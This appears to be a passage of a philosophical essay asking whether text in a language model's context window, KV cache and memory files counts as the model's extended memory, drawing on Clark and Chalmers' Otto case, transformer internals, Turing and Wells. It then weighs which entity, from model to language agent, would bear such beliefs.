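# Text in the Context Window as a Language Model's Extended Memory

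## Otto's notebook, and what a language model reads and writes

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model halfway through a long task therefore carries its progress forward largely as text: the user's messages, its own earlier output, and perhaps notes it saved to a file. Some of this text reads like a record of beliefs and intentions. According to the extended mind thesis, a position in the philosophy of mind from 1998, a written record can be part of a person's memory if the person uses it the way other people use what they remember. The question is whether a language model's text can also be part of its memory or is only something the model uses.

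A language model that tells someone "the museum is on 53rd Street" could have got the address in at least four ways. It may have learned the fact in training, in which case the weights hold it in some form and the sentence need not exist anywhere. A user may have typed the sentence a moment ago. The model may have written it while working out a route, before giving its answer. Or the model may have saved it in a file last week and opened the file again this morning. The person asking for directions gets the same answer in all four cases, but it is far from obvious that we should say in each case that the system believes the museum is there.

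### The argument from the notebook

The museum comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Hardly anyone would deny that she believed this before she called it to mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. Their argument comes to this:

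1. What makes a piece of stored information a belief is the role it plays, above all in guiding action.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the role for him that Inga's memory of the address plays for her.
3. Whether the information lies inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
4. So Otto believes, before he looks, that the museum is on 53rd Street, and the notebook entry is part of what that belief consists in.

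The natural reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street after he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, and describes it as still the most common response. He answers that one could equally say that Inga believes her memory holds the address, consults it, and then forms a belief about the street. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without needing beliefs about it. If Otto uses the notebook with as little thought, adding a belief about the notebook complicates every explanation of his actions and explains nothing further. This answer depends on the assumption about Otto's habits, though. If he opens the notebook wondering whether he copied the address correctly, he does have beliefs about it, and the two-step describes him rather well.

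Clark and Chalmers also consider ways in which Inga's access to the address might be better than Otto's. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga's memory is vulnerable too, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain and she forgets things when she drinks. Her memory also has a faster link to the rest of her mind. In reply, they imagine her friend Lucy, whose biological memory has an unusually poor link. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the information without a struggle. They then add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks there instead. On their view, the two men have different beliefs, and the difference lies entirely in their notebooks.

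The premise about location rests on a rule of thumb that Clark later called the Parity Principle. If something outside the head helps with a task by carrying out a process that we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened inside the head, then that thing is part of the person's cognitive process (Clark's later wording adds "for that time"). The original example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their imagination, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including 200 to select the button. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant seems to be part of the player's mind, and it does the same computation as the button.

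The principle removes one reason for keeping something out of the mind, its location. It gives no account of what we would count as memory or belief if we did find it in a head. For that, Clark and Chalmers fall back on the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- The information in it is directly available to him without difficulty.
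- On retrieving information from it, he automatically endorses it.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook as a consequence of that endorsement.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial but call the fourth, past endorsement, "arguable", because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. Clark's later list drops this condition. Otto's notebook meets the conditions on that list, but a book in one's home library does not. Google on a phone also fails, because people do not automatically endorse what a search turns up. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Someone who sometimes answers "I don't know" without opening the diary that holds the answer has a weaker claim than Otto to believe what is written there. Clark and Chalmers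 accept that in intermediate cases there may be no fact of the matter.

### What the thesis claims, and what it leaves alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that a state counts as a belief, or any other type of mental state, because of the part it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal makeup. On a simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. On this version, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether it has neurons or silicon. The encyclopedia's entry on *Belief* (2006) makes a comparison with hard drives, which may be plastic or steel and may use tape or lasers, but count as hard drives because of what they do for a computer. Likewise, a belief is a state that perception and inference typically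 produce, that combines with desires to produce intentions, and that a sincere speaker will tend to assert.

Functionalism makes it possible to ask the question about language models, because it doesn't restrict belief to brains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that if these models represent things in a sufficiently complex way, they might count as believers on more theories of belief than philosophers used to expect. A reader who rejects functionalism has little reason to accept the first premise about Otto, and the argument depends on that premise.

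Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) contrasts the extended view, on which outside things are literally parts of a person's cognitive states, with a more modest embedded view, on which cognition depends very heavily on outside props but still happens inside the organism. Rupert's example of embedded cognition is a man who wants to speak to his best friend in a room where nothing else is alive. He can scan for signs of life and turn that way, without matching every object against a stored picture of the friend. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of his mind. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook is a prop in the same sense. Otto depends on it, but his beliefs are in his head, including the belief that the notebook holds the address.

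Both views predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street, so showing that he relies on his notebook, no matter how heavily, can't settle which view is right. Rupert argues that when the two explain the facts equally well, we should keep the embedded view because it disturbs less of what we already accept. Wheeler, who has himself defended extended cognition, agrees that its supporters bear the burden of proof. Most objections to the parity argument are aimed at the step from Otto's heavy reliance on the notebook to the claim that it is part of his mind.

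The notebook argument concerns only what philosophers call standing beliefs, which a person holds even while not using them, and not occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street is standing while she sleeps and becomes occurrent when she looks for the street sign. Clark and Chalmers place Otto's standing belief in the notebook, but they allow that his conscious experience, including whatever passes through his mind as he reads the entry, may depend only on what happens inside him. The nearest counterpart to that standing belief in a language model is a line in a file that the model has not yet opened. Text that the model is processing is harder to classify. It is in use in one sense, but it may run to hundreds of pages, most of which may have no bearing on the next word.

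The extended mind thesis is different from a similarly named view that Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge defended in the 1970s, which holds that the content of a thought can depend on the thinker's surroundings. In Putnam's example, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on another planet both think "water is wet", but the liquid in the duplicate's rivers has a different chemical make-up, so their thoughts are about different substances. This view concerns what thoughts mean and leaves open where they are located. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn, which must be caused by the sun but is still on the skin. The person and the duplicate also behave identically, whereas Otto and Twin Otto end up on different streets. Putnam's and Burge's view bears on whether the words "53rd Street" in a language model's output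 refer to a street in Manhattan. Answering that question would not settle whether a file containing those words is part of a mind.

### The parts of a model and of an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Its neural network takes in a sequence of tokens and, in a single run called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network on the longer sequence. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people attribute intentions to generative AI, stresses that the model creates its answer at that moment, token by token, rather than looking it up in an external memory.

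The context window is the sequence of tokens, up to a maximum length, that the model can read when it produces the next one. If the museum's address has dropped out of the window and is not stored in the weights, the model cannot use it. Engineers keep some of the network's internal results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token.

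Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When asked for the best subway stop, a model might first write that the user wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, that the museum is on 53rd Street, and that a particular station is therefore the closest. Those tokens are then part of the context window, and later passes can use them just as they use the user's question.

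The harness is a layer of ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs tools such as web search, and stores files. In *LLMs have no memory*, the newsletter writer fromkavi describes it as the program between the user and the model, gives ChatGPT and Claude Code as examples, and points out that it supplies a transcript of the whole session with every new message. This is partly why the model seems to remember the conversation. When the window fills up, the harness may replace the earlier part of the session with a summary, which may or may not include the address.

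A memory file is text that the harness keeps outside the context window and that the system can load later. The model, the harness and the stored text together make up a language agent, which works in a loop that Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, summarize as observing, reasoning, acting and repeating. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, argues that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model, and that anyone studying what such systems can do has to say which of the two they tested. Anyone attributing a belief also has to say whether they mean the model or the agent, because if the address is only in a memory file, the agent can produce it but the bare model cannot.

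*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) sorts methods for giving language models memory by whether they store it in the weights, as readable text, or as vectors, which are lists of numbers internal to the network. Only the readable text resembles a notebook.

### What a model has besides its text

Researchers have begun to apply Otto's case to agents. Khan and Lipizzi read the first two notebook conditions as a demand for speed. When one step of the model's reasoning takes about a second, a store that answers in about 100 microseconds can count, in their view, as part of the agent's working memory, while a store that takes 110 milliseconds over a network is more like a service the agent consults. But they found that speed was not enough. In one of their experiments, the agents saved up to 17 items in the fast store and then read from it once per run, so they concluded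 that the endorsement condition failed. *The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and claims that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the transformer alone, because the files do what a larger context window would do.

Both arguments assume that the context window is already part of the system and compare the files with it. It is harder to decide whether the window itself belongs inside. The parity principle helps less here, because applying it means considering what we would say if a process went on in the head, and nobody has settled what a language model's head is. Chalmers's later account of the thesis makes the question harder still. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, he concedes that the 1998 paper never stated a single official thesis, and proposes defining the thesis in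 terms of extension through perception and action, as when Otto sees his notebook and writes in it. He contrasts Otto with Diva, a patient whose brain connects directly to a silicon circuit that restores her lost ability to do division. Even opponents of the extended mind accept that Diva's circuit is part of her thinking. A model's own earlier words resemble Otto's notebook in that they reach the model through the same input as a stranger's message, but they are closer to Diva's circuit in that they arrive on every pass without any act of looking.

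Without his notebook, Otto would still want to see the exhibition, know how to read, recognise his own handwriting and trust what he wrote, so the notebook extends a lasting inner life that he already has. Without its text, a model certainly still has its weights, but these are the same in every conversation and hold no trace of this user or this errand. There may be more than the weights while a conversation is running. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which one model is swapped for another partway through a line, just after the words "His hunger", when the first model was on course to end the line with "rabbit". The new model receives the words but not the internal vectors that were carrying the plan. If that is right, a model carries forward more than the text, though it remains unclear how much more.

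One could take these facts in two ways. Perhaps the text cannot extend the model's mind, because there is no lasting mind there to extend. Or perhaps the text is the greater part of whatever memory the system has, so that the model resembles an Otto who is nearly all notebook. Testing how the system uses a sentence will not tell us which, unless we first know what is doing the using. That suggests an order of work for anyone who has to judge a particular piece of text:

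1. Find out what persists from one token to the next, and whether the text or something else carries it.
2. Fix the bearer, meaning the entity to which the belief or intention would belong.
3. Test how that bearer uses the text: whether the text is available when it matters, whether the bearer acts on it without checking, and whether written reasoning, saved notes and plans do the work they describe.
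4. Decide whether that use makes the text part of a mind or leaves it a prop.

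## Establishing what persists from one token to the next

A running model carries forward both the text and vectors for every token it has processed. Later tokens draw on those vectors rather than on the words themselves, so reading the transcript isn't quite enough to learn what the model retains about the museum. Yet engineers routinely discard the vectors and rebuild them from the words. To find out what carries the museum's address, we have to look at what happens inside one forward pass and what remains afterward.

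### Generating one token

Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. Suppose its context so far ends with "the museum is on 53rd" and, for simplicity, that "53rd" is a single token.

1. The model looks up "53rd" in a table and gets a vector of 8,192 numbers, the token's embedding.
2. The vector passes through 80 layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.
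3. In each layer, the model computes 8 key vectors and 8 value vectors from the running vector, with 128 numbers in each, and appends them to the KV cache. A key works like an index entry for the kind of information a token offers, and the value holds the information.
4. The layer also computes 64 query vectors and compares them with the keys of every token so far. Each comparison gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. The model averages the values by those weights and adds the result to the running vector. A second part of the layer then processes that vector without looking at other tokens.
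5. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens.
6. Software draws one of them, say "Street", and appends it to the sequence. The next pass starts with "Street" at step 1.

For a single query, the average in step 4 is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + aₜvₜ, where the v's are the values of all tokens up to the current one and the a's are their weights. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, computing this sum requires the keys and values of every token but only the newest token's query. So engineers store keys and values and discard old queries.

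The model doesn't revise existing cache entries. If the user mentions a page later that the museum has moved, the vectors for "53rd" stay the same, and the correction can affect the answer only through the vectors of later tokens. Information also moves only upward through the network's layers. Layer 60 reads keys and values that layer 60 computed for earlier tokens, so whatever the model computes about "53rd" at that depth is available to layer 60 and above in later passes, but never to layer 10. Information from the top layers can return to the bottom only through the token that the software draws.

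Until the next pass begins, that token has no keys or values, and "Street" exists only as text. If the software had drawn "Avenue" instead, the cache would be the same at this point. So even with the cache in full use, the model needs the text to record which token the software drew and to return results from the upper layers to the lower ones.

### How much the cache holds

The size of the cache follows from the dimensions above. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the general formula, which counts keys and values separately and multiplies by layers, key-value heads, numbers per head and bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, the count per token is

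2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers.

At 2 bytes each, that makes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 kB. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most log₂(128,000) bits, or just under 17. The cache therefore uses roughly 150,000 times as much space per token as it takes to record which token it is. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 21 kB as a list of tokens and about 3.3 GB in the cache.

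Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?*, base an argument on the links through which a token draws on earlier ones, which they call "attention streams". By their count, when Llama 3 70B processes token 101, it draws on 64,000 of these streams (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. They count key-value heads, each shared by eight query heads, so counting query heads would give 512,000. They illustrate the process with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", the model retrieves what it represented about "Michael", combines the two into a representation of the basketball player, and looks up in its weights what he is known for. At "plays", it retrieves that result and predicts "basketball". The words "plays basketball" are not in the text, but the model has already stored something to that effect.

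The figure of 64,000 comes from a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that only the transcript and the weights link one pass to the next, and that this is too thin a link for a lasting subject. The figure is misleading as a measure of information. Beckmann and Butlin describe the streams as independent, but one model computed all of them from the same 100 tokens, which carry at most 1,700 bits. Given the weights, the streams give a later pass no information beyond what those tokens already determine. A better argument for the streams is that they save computation. The model has already identified Jordan, and later passes can use the result without identifying him again. Similarly, by the time the model answers a question about the museum, the vectors for "53rd" may already encode that this is a street in Manhattan and that it is where the user wants to go.

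### Deleting the cache and rebuilding it

*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model whose forward pass involves no randomness, the cache is a function of the token sequence. All the randomness in the cache comes from sampling the tokens, and the text records which tokens were sampled. The paper describes the cache as "a particular learned encoding" of the tokens so far.

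Qasim and colleagues had six small models, of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens twice, once with the usual cache and once without it. The models took the most probable token each time. Without the cache, they processed the whole sequence from the beginning for every new token. All 30 tokens matched on all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

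A shortcut that rebuilds keys and values from saved residual vectors failed on one of the six models, Gemma 3 4B. Many of that model's layers attend only to a recent stretch of text, and the shortcut ignored both that restriction and how those layers number positions. The model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. But the same model's output had matched token for token when it reran the text from scratch, so the failure came from the shortcut and is not evidence against the lemma.

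Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, got a very different result. They ran three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without the cache, for up to 128 tokens. The two versions diverged in every case because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the model adds numbers in a different order when it uses the cache. When they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the differences in the chosen tokens disappeared.

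The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Qasim and colleagues' proof of exactness assumes that both routes perform their operations in the same order, but Chodavarapu and Xu found that this isn't true of standard 16-bit software. Length probably matters too, since a single changed token counts as a divergence and a run of 128 tokens has more chances to diverge than a run of 30. The teams also used different models, hardware and software, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

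Rounding can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together), again always taking the most probable token. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The runs diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch size as the largest source of such differences and describes a fix that uses versions of the basic operations whose results do not depend on batch size.

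So the cache contains the effects of past rounding, which the text leaves out. These effects depend slightly on how many other requests the server was handling at the time. But it would be odd to call them a memory, because they have nothing to do with the museum or the user. Beckmann and Butlin judge the rounding differences plausibly too small to alter what the vectors represent. When the differences do change which of two close candidates is chosen, the chosen token enters the text, and every later rebuild of the cache includes it.

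Rebuilding the cache is ordinary during a conversation, since successive messages may go to servers in different cities. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the standard practice is to send the text and let the new server recompute the cache, because storing and moving the cache costs too much. If the new server runs the same model, it produces nearly the same vectors. The only real difference is that it reads the earlier output from the transcript instead of sampling it again. A different model has to compute its own vectors, as in the swap after "His hunger". Whether one lasting subject survives either change is a question about the bearer. The gap between servers matters most for what persists, because no server then has a cache for the conversation, and the museum's address exists only in the text and perhaps in the weights.

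### When the transcript differs from what the model processed

The lemma applies to the exact sequence of tokens that the model processed, which may not be the transcript the user sees. Much of the difference comes from the chain of thought. According to a help page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its interface for developers returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's software sends back with each new message. Whether Claude then reads them depends on the model version. As of late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the interface keeps earlier thinking blocks by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. It strips them on older Opus and Sonnet models and on Haiku models up to 4.5.

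Suppose the model's answer in the subway example gives only the name of a station. If the interface strips the reasoning before the next message, the address is no longer in the window. The model may well produce the address again, from its weights or by working backwards from the station, but it won't be retrieving what it wrote earlier.

Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that clearing thinking blocks invalidates the cache from the point of clearing. The model then has to recompute everything after that point, including the vectors for the answer, without the reasoning. The original vectors could have preserved some of the reasoning, because the model computed them while the reasoning was in view.

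Even models that keep their reasoning can lose access to it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each thinking block on the newer Claude models is tied to everything before it in the conversation, to the model that wrote it and, for some models, to the customer's account. If a developer changes an earlier message, the request either fails or goes through without the affected blocks, depending on a setting. If the developer switches to a model that can't read the blocks, the interface leaves them out and "Claude answers without that reasoning". For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the blocks of Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 can read them again when the conversation returns to it. A detail recorded only in the reasoning, such as an address, could therefore be missing from one reply and return in the next, even though the user sees no change in the conversation.

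OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar rule. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's interface automatically drops later reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. The stated purpose is to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning and training their own models on it. Earendil, a software company, complains in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that providers now return encrypted reasoning, encrypted summaries of earlier context, and answers based on web pages that the customer's software never receives, so the transcript on a user's machine shows only part of the session. This is a serious practical obstacle to judging what a system believes, because the text that determines the system's state may exist in full only on the provider's servers.

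The harness's summaries have a similar effect, since a detail that a summary omits can influence the answer only if something else preserves it.

Some systems keep the text but discard part of the cache. *RoCoKV* (2026) describes a method that scores the cached entries of reasoning tokens partly by how similar they are to recent context, and favours discarding redundant ones. If the model has repeated "53rd Street" six times in its reasoning, the method may discard some of those entries even though all six sentences remain in the text. Qasim and colleagues compared five other discarding methods with a full cache, on two small models, and found that at most 28% of the tokens matched. In such a system, the full text contains more than the model has available, and recomputing the cache from it would produce a richer state than the one the model was in.

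The word "text" is also too narrow for some systems. A single request to a current Claude model can include up to 600 images or PDF pages, which also sit in the context window. A photograph of the museum's entrance with a street sign could supply the address. Some research models pass a vector from one reasoning step to the next, where an ordinary model would pass a sampled token. It may still be possible to reproduce their state by rerunning the whole process from the original input, but there would be no written steps to read.

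### Why determining a state is different from being that state

Apart from these exceptions, the text and the weights together determine the model's internal state. It doesn't follow that the text is that state, or that describing the vectors is just another way of describing the transcript. People on both sides of the argument about extended memory could get this wrong. Someone who thinks the text is the system's memory might cite the lemma as proof, while someone who thinks the opposite might point to gigabytes of vectors and dismiss the text as a by-product.

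Inga's memory is whatever in her now enables her to walk to 53rd Street. Even if her brain at birth and a complete record of everything that has happened to her since together determined what she remembers today, nobody would call the record her memory, because it only shows how her memory came about.

Models give more direct evidence for the distinction between the transcript and the state. Two models that read the same transcript compute different vectors, of different sizes, and neither model can use the other's. If the transcript were the state, both models would be in the same state. The state can't be the transcript together with the weights either, because both stay the same while the model processes the transcript, and something changes when the model works out where the museum is.

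Qasim and colleagues also tested what happens when the text and the vectors conflict. They ran a small model on two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other asking what language people speak in France. Partway through the run on the French question, they replaced its residual vectors with those from the Australian one. The model answered "Canberra", whichever of its 30 layers they chose for the swap. This is not surprising, since the layers above the swap have no other input, but it clearly shows that the output follows the vectors when they conflict with the text.

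Qasim and colleagues call the cache "entirely redundant", and for an engineer they are right, because the model can recompute the keys and values if the cache is deleted. But the phrase would mislead a philosopher into thinking that the model doesn't need them. Even in the runs without a cache, every pass recomputed the keys and values of all the earlier tokens and used them to choose the next one.

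The comparison with Inga breaks down in one way that favours the text. Nobody rebuilds Inga from a record of her life, whereas engineers rebuild models' caches from text every day. When the provider has discarded the cache between messages, the text is what makes the model's next reply depend on this conversation and not another. The text is then rather like a standing belief while its owner sleeps. So a system could store the address as text even though it uses it as vectors. Otto's case in Clark and Chalmers is similar, since his notebook stores the address and something in his head uses it when he reads the entry.

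### Turing's note and Wells's tape

The idea of a worker who keeps nothing in his head between steps is much older than language models. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) wanted to show that a simple machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. His main argument refers to the state of mind of the "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations. In part III of section 9, he replaces the state of mind with "a more physical and definite counterpart", a written note. The computer can stop at any time and forget the work, provided he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing then supposes that the computer does only one step at a sitting, so each note must tell him how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on his paper tape together completely determine the state of progress. Turing combines the two into a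 single string, the "state formula", and assumes that fixed rules lead from each string to the next.

A language model without a cache works in almost exactly this way. It does one step, retains nothing of its own from it, and starts again from the written record. The weights correspond to Turing's fixed rules. The main difference is that Turing's computer has to write a complete note, because anything he leaves out is lost, while a model's transcript doesn't have to say what the model was about to do. The line "the museum is on 53rd Street" contains no instruction to look for a station next, but the same weights, run over the same words, will probably arrive at that step again. An ordinary transcript is therefore closer to the symbols on the tape than to the note, although a chain of thought that ends "now find the nearest station" looks more like a note of instructions.

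Turing's passage supports the claim about determination but not the claim about identity. He calls the note a counterpart of the state of mind and shows that it can replace the state of mind in an argument about calculation, but the note doesn't have to be a mental state to do this. His view may also have changed. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* reads the early Turing as treating memory and computation as public in nature, and finds that he no longer did so after the mid-1940s.

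Andrew Wells drew a bolder conclusion from the same paper. A Turing machine consists of a tape, which holds symbols, and a control, which reads and writes the tape and has a fixed number of internal states. Most computational theories of mind put both inside the head. In his doctoral thesis, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Wells proposes that the brain is the control and the person's environment is the tape. His example is a pedestrian who has been told to turn left at the first set of traffic lights. Until the lights appear, an internal state ("looking for traffic lights") mostly explains the walking. The lights then mostly explain the turn, although every step depends on both. Wells therefore distinguishes control memory, which is the control's current state, from tape memory, which is the symbols the control can read.

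The words in a context window fit Wells's description of a tape better than the human environment does. He admits that a tape needs a finite set of symbols and that the world doesn't obviously supply one, since there is no limit to the shapes that can count as a "3", but a model's vocabulary is finite by design. He also admits that symbols on a tape stay the same until the control returns to them, while objects in the world may not. Tokens in the context window also stay the same unless the harness edits them. A user can also write on this tape, which is hard to reconcile with the tape being part of the control.

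The window is a poor match for Wells's tape in one respect. Wells's control can observe only a limited part of a potentially endless tape at a time, whereas a model can attend to its whole window, which has a maximum length. It may be better to compare the window with the part of the tape currently in view, and the files an agent keeps elsewhere with the rest of the tape. Under either comparison, the address is part of the tape as long as "the address" refers to the words themselves.

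The cache is harder to classify. It grows by one entry per token, as a tape does, but only this model can read it, and it holds the results of the model's processing of the words, which suggests control memory. If we count it as control memory, a model that keeps its cache stores the address partly in control memory, while a model that recomputes everything stores it only on the tape, even though the two produce the same answers apart from rounding. An engineer could therefore move the memory across Wells's line by changing a setting that no user would notice.

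Someone who judges minds by behaviour alone will conclude that the line doesn't matter here. A functionalist who cares about how a system is organised inside can still insist on it, but must then accept that the setting changes what kind of memory the system has. Wells doesn't need to keep the tape out of the mind, because he counts the organism and its environment together as the cognitive system. But he starts from an organism already there to read the tape, whereas in a model without a cache, only the unchanging weights persist from one pass to the next.

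## Deciding whose memory the text would be

Otto existed before his notebook did, and his skin is a rough boundary that people can argue about. A language model has no such boundary, so we have to specify what the line "the museum is on 53rd Street" would be inside of before we can say whether it is inside or outside. The candidates range from the model itself to a whole agent with its files, and the same line can be inside one and outside another.

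Philosophers call the choice among them the individuation problem. It arises even for people who doubt that machines have minds. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that someone who attributes mental states to language models only as a useful fiction still has to decide which entity to attribute them to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, comes at the problem by asking what people are addressing when they chat with a model. On Beckmann and Butlin's summary, he looks for something that

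- really processes the inputs and produces the outputs,
- lasts through the conversation,
- has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires, or seems to,
- has the beliefs and desires that it appears to have, and
- is a single unified system.

None of these criteria refers to where text is stored, so they can give us a reason to accept a bearer before we ask whether its text is part of its memory.

### Five candidates

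Strictly speaking, the model is the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. Whatever it learned about the museum in training is inside it. Text in the context window is an input, so it lies outside the model, as do memory files. Chalmers rejects the model as the thing we talk to because it is abstract, never changes during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to fit any one set of beliefs. Suppose one user writes that the museum is on 53rd Street and another, repeating Twin Otto's mistake, writes 51st. The same model serves both users and gives each directions to the address they gave. If the text were the model's memory, the model would remember both addresses at once, even though neither had changed it.

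Text enters a single forward pass as input. Something in the pass might amount to an occurrent belief about the museum, but the pass can't hold a standing belief, because it ends as soon as it has produced its output.

Successive messages in a conversation may go to different servers, and each server handles many conversations at once. Treating the text as a machine's memory would therefore split one conversation among several owners and mix many conversations together in each. Philosophers have turned instead to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* borrows Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on a website, which a customer can rely on even though no single machine holds it.

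The context text straddles the boundary of a virtual instance, which takes in and produces words but works with its own vectors in between. When a server has discarded those vectors between messages, either the words are part of the instance or the instance has nothing of its own until the next message arrives. A memory file is outside the instance until the harness loads it. Of all the candidates, the virtual instance is most like Otto, because it has states of its own and a notebook outside them. Unlike Otto, though, the instance that opens the file this morning did not write or endorse the address in it, because the instance that saved it last week ended with its conversation. How much this matters depends on whether a belief must have been endorsed in the past, a condition Clark and Chalmers called arguable.

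Some services switch models during a conversation, for example by sending easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. A virtual instance ends at the switch, but a thread continues, because it is a series of runs in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The transcript is essential to a thread because passing it on connects the runs. Memory files are outside the thread until something loads them. Replacing a long history with a summary is a borderline case, because the next run inherits something but perhaps not the address.

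Finally, the text could be the memory of the language agent, which consists of the model, the harness and the stored text. The window and the memory files are part of the agent by definition. Only new material, such as a user's latest message or a web page, comes from outside, as news of the exhibition did for Otto. The agent can last through any number of conversations.

| Candidate bearer | How long it lasts | Text in the context window | Memory file | Is the parity argument needed? |
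|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | As long as the weights | Outside, as input | Outside | Yes, but the model retains nothing from using the text |
| Forward pass | One token | Across the edge, as input | Outside unless loaded | It has little use, since a pass can't hold a standing belief |
| Virtual instance | One conversation with one model | Across the edge, with words outside and vectors inside | Outside until loaded | Yes, for files and arguably for the transcript |
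| Thread | One conversation, across models | Inside, as the link between steps | Outside until loaded | Only for files |
| Language agent | As long as the files and harness | Inside, apart from new input | Inside | No |

There may be no single right choice. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems might conceive of themselves, suggests that many of these conceptions are probably stable. For a sentence in the context window, the practical choice is usually between the virtual instance and the thread, which differ only when the model changes. For a saved file, the agent is the obvious candidate and has the most explicit defence.

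### Beliefs as sentences in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, ask whether things can go well or badly for an AI system. They first have to ask whether any AI system has a mental life, since the main theories of wellbeing all give mental life some role. They choose language agents because these are the strongest candidates.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent running on GPT-3.5, with a written backstory that covers its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". It then prompts the model to score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. The program also adds these conclusions and plans to the stream. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's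 Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex and look for the agent's beliefs in its memory stream. They argue that the best candidate for a belief is a sentence there with the same content, and that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". They test this proposal against several theories of belief.

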